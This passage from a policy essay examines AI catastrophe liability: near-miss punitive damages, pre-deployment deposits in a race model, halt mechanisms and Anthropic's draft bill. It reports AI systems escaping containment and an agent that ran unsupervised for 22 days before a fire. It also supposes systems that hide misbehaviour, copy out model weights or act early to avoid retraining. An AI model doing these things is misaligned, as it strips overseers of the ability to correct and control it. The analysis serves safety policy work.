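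The most troubling objection, which Weil admits worries him, is that developers might prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. In the $10 trillion example, suppose a filter costs $5 million and blocks 90% of near misses but no catastrophes. It cuts the expected punitive damages from $10 million to $1 million, so the developer buys it, and most of the warnings disappear while the danger remains. Under Weil's test, a court might also award less for the remaining near misses, since preventing them does so little to prevent a catastrophe. If the court instead raised the award to $100 billion because near misses had become ten times rarer, few developers could pay.

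Under Weil's insurance requirement, a regulator would set the amount of cover based on the worst harm it thinks a system could do. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so it has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what it could pay. Punitive damages for near misses could give it a reason, but some states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Legislators there who wanted both of Weil's remedies would have to change that rule.

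### Payment before deployment

Damages for near misses cannot deter a developer that doesn't expect any. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes that developers put up money before they deploy a highly capable system. The money would be held in escrow by an independent custodian or as a catastrophe bond by a separate legal entity. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would lose the money, whether or not anything went wrong. The forfeiture has to be triggered before a catastrophe because nobody would be left to pay or collect after an existential one.

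Tan bases the proposal on a model of a race between two players. Suppose whoever deploys first wins a prize worth $500 billion, deployment costs $50 billion, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each player loses $10 trillion.

| | First to deploy | The other player |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | $450 billion | $0 |
| Cost of deployment | −$50 billion | $0 |
| Expected loss from catastrophe | −$1,000 billion | −$1,000 billion |
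| Total | −$600 billion | −$1,000 billion |

Both players expect to lose, but going first is better by $400 billion, so each hurries. If the catastrophe were ten times larger, the totals would be −$9,600 billion for going first and −$10,000 billion for waiting, so going first would still be better by $400 billion. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" because the loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a player goes first or waits, and so drops out of the comparison. A deposit that only the first player can lose does not cancel, so in this example any deposit above $400 billion would make waiting the better choice.

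Tan's general rule is that the first player should stand to lose twice what the catastrophe would cost each player, so that it accounts for the harm to both. In this case, that means a deposit of $20 trillion. He accepts that nobody could post such a sum, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. His equations seem to overstate the amount. In them, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe, which has a 10% chance, but in the scheme he describes, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. A certain loss of $2 trillion has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $20 trillion, though even $2 trillion is more than any AI company could set aside.

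The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could keep both from deploying, it would save each player an expected $1 trillion, and a larger catastrophe would give them more reason to wait. Tan cites a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

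A firm breaks an autonomy limit by running an agent unsupervised, whether or not harm follows, so the limit already has the kind of trigger Tan wants. But if officials learn of breaches only through incidents, they will still impose the penalty too late. The deposit works only if someone checks for a certificate before the system runs, which means supervising firms before harm occurs.

Under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic harm bill, strict liability begins only after harm on the scale of 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill counts harm per event or over any 12 months, so it could cover ten accidents in a year that each killed ten people. But a developer whose model escaped and was caught before it hurt anyone would face no strict liability under the bill, and nobody could pay the damages from a $10 trillion disaster. The bill is most useful for harms between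 $1 billion and whatever the developer and its insurers can afford.

### Stopping a system in time

A penalty can deter even if it comes years after a violation, provided the firm expects it and expects to survive that long. A halt is useful only if someone notices the violation, decides to act and stops the system before the harm becomes irreversible.

| Step | Case or rule | Time taken or allowed |
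|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hugging Face finds OpenAI's agents | At most 5 days |
| Notice | Anthropic finds its January intrusion | About 7 months |
| Report | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days after the company learns |
| Order a halt | California suspends Cruise's permits | 22 days after the crash |
| Carry out a halt | OpenAI's internal control system | 35 seconds after the order |
| Punish | Jury verdict against Tesla | More than 6 years after the crash |

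Some harms leave enough time to intervene. Marlow's agent ran unsupervised for 22 days before the fire, and the drums took three days to arrive after it ordered the forty truckloads. Other harms may happen too fast to stop or stay hidden until people are hurt. If an agent sends its developer's model weights to an outside server over a 10-gigabit connection, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes, and nobody can recall the copies. If someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen, months may pass before its release, but outsiders may see nothing until people fall ill.

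OpenAI halted some of its own work twice in 2026. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company would pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what the company did after a research model gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

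These pauses suggest that a developer can stop quickly once it decides to, and that it can decide to after a near miss, without a court order. But the first pause evidently did not prevent the second containment failure, which came about a month after the announcement. OpenAI itself also chose when to stop and resume, and a developer further behind in a race might have carried on. A 35-second halt also doesn't help much if the company takes months to notice the problem.

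A court can order an unwilling company to stop. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, sometimes before hearing from the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking a longer preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion harm would fail that test, even though it might justify spending millions of dollars on prevention. After a near miss, a plaintiff can argue more convincingly that something similar will happen again. Injunctions, like near-miss damages, therefore work less well against harms that come without warning.

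### When Anthropic's draft bill would allow a halt

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block a dangerous model before it hurts anyone, but only on narrow grounds. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds resemble the Future of Life Institute's, but they apply to threatened harm instead of completed harm, so officials could in principle act in time.

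To block a model, the Commerce Department would first have to petition a federal court and persuade a judge. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft bill does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

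The draft would bar other federal agencies, state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence, and the developers they evaluate could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits.

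Requiring the risk to be imminent would probably rule out many of the cases that matter most. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster sometime in the next three years. The expected loss is $100 billion, but the department would struggle to prove that the disaster is imminent. If the model gave no sign of danger, the department would have no evidence to show the judge.

There is still good reason to involve a court, because officials acting alone could abuse the power to block a model. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly because the executive branch had already targeted the company. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company would have to obey first and appeal afterwards. This seems better suited to fast harms, especially if the law required a judge to review the order within a few days.

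The draft is also weaker than the policy Anthropic presented in June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes a company spokesperson saying that the draft represents the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes that framework as a testing regime, like the one for aircraft, in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail, and a failed test is much easier to prove than an imminent disaster.

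After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, also said the draft leaves out some things the company would like to see in law. One reason Cimino gave is that the company is still working out whether its newer ideas about pacing AI development can be put into a bill.

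### Whether early incidents will be small

Weil gives several reasons to expect small failures before large ones. Some flawed systems will have modest or short-term goals and no reason to avoid detection after achieving them. Others may have goals beyond their capabilities, so their attempts to seize resources will fail after harming a few people. A system might also deliberately act too early because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals if it waits.

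The incidents of 2026 fit this picture, since no one is known to have died and the companies changed their practices afterwards.

Weil adds that liability can deter developers before any near miss has occurred, as long as the law is clear in advance and they believe a dangerous system would probably produce a near miss before a catastrophe. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, thinks ten near misses would be better than one, because juries vary and some victims may not sue.

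Suppose near misses are nine times as common as catastrophes and both occur randomly at steady rates. The chance that the first event is a near miss is then 90%. If people notice only a quarter of near misses, the chance that they notice at least one before the first catastrophe falls to 69%.

The rates may not stay steady, however, as systems become more capable. Filan worries about systems that are either harmless or able to do great damage and get away with it. Such a system would produce few moderate failures, and we could learn little about it from the clumsy mistakes of weaker models. Developers will also train their models to stop the misbehaviour they can see, so the misbehaviour that remains may be mostly hidden from them. Because a popular model runs in many copies, a flaw that appears only in unusual conditions might appear in thousands of places on the same day.

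In *The limits of liability*, Weil accepts that liability would give developers too little incentive to prevent uninsurable harms that are likely to come without warning. He sees no strong reason to think such harms are typical, but he would want other policies for them.

Even a clear warning might not slow a race. In Tan's model, a small disaster may convince both players that a large one would be worse than they had thought, but the amount of damage cancels out of their decision, so they keep racing. If each believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning can make them go faster. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90% chance. If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage, the difference gives the developer an extra $500 billion incentive to deploy first. If a warning doubles its estimate of the damage, that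 extra incentive doubles to $1 trillion. Tan thinks a warning would help only if it led governments to change the players' incentives, for example by requiring deposits or making the winner share the prize.

OpenAI's September pause counts somewhat against this model, because the company stopped work on its most capable AI systems for 11 days while its rivals kept going. But an 11-day delay is a small sacrifice and doesn't show that a developer would accept a six-month one.

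The evidence so far supports waiting for near misses before acting on agents like today's, as long as someone looks for those near misses. It gives much less reason to wait with systems that are far more capable or better at hiding what they do.

### Testing whether near misses come first

Researchers could start by measuring how quickly incidents become rarer as they become more harmful. Damages for near misses can deter a $50 billion developer from risking a $10 trillion disaster only if near misses are 200 times as common as the disaster. If a near miss causes about $1 billion in harm, the disaster is four tenfold steps larger, so incidents would have to become at least 3.8 times rarer with each step. Near misses would be 10,000 times as common as the disaster if incidents became ten times rarer with each step, but only 16 times as common, well short of the required 200, if they became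 twice as rare.

A pattern among incidents that cause less than $1 billion in harm might not hold at $10 trillion, especially if the largest harms have different causes. Researchers could test this by training 20 versions of a model with different precautions and giving each one simulated opportunities for minor and catastrophic misconduct. If the precautions that halve minor misconduct also halve catastrophic misconduct, punishing near misses should reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they leave catastrophic misconduct unchanged, making developers pay damages for near misses would mainly teach them to hide the warning signs. The results would be less reliable if the models could tell they were in a simulation.

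Mock trials could show whether juries can estimate small risks. Researchers could give 50 juries the evidence from old industrial accidents without the failure rates that engineers later established, then compare the juries' estimates with those rates. If the estimates were scattered but right on average, Weil's reply would hold for developers rich enough to pay the largest awards.

The government could test halts by staging violations without warning the staff who have to respond, and timing each step from the breach to the shutdown. A halt that typically took two hours would be fast enough to stop a fraud that builds up over a week, but not an agent that copies model weights in 13 minutes.
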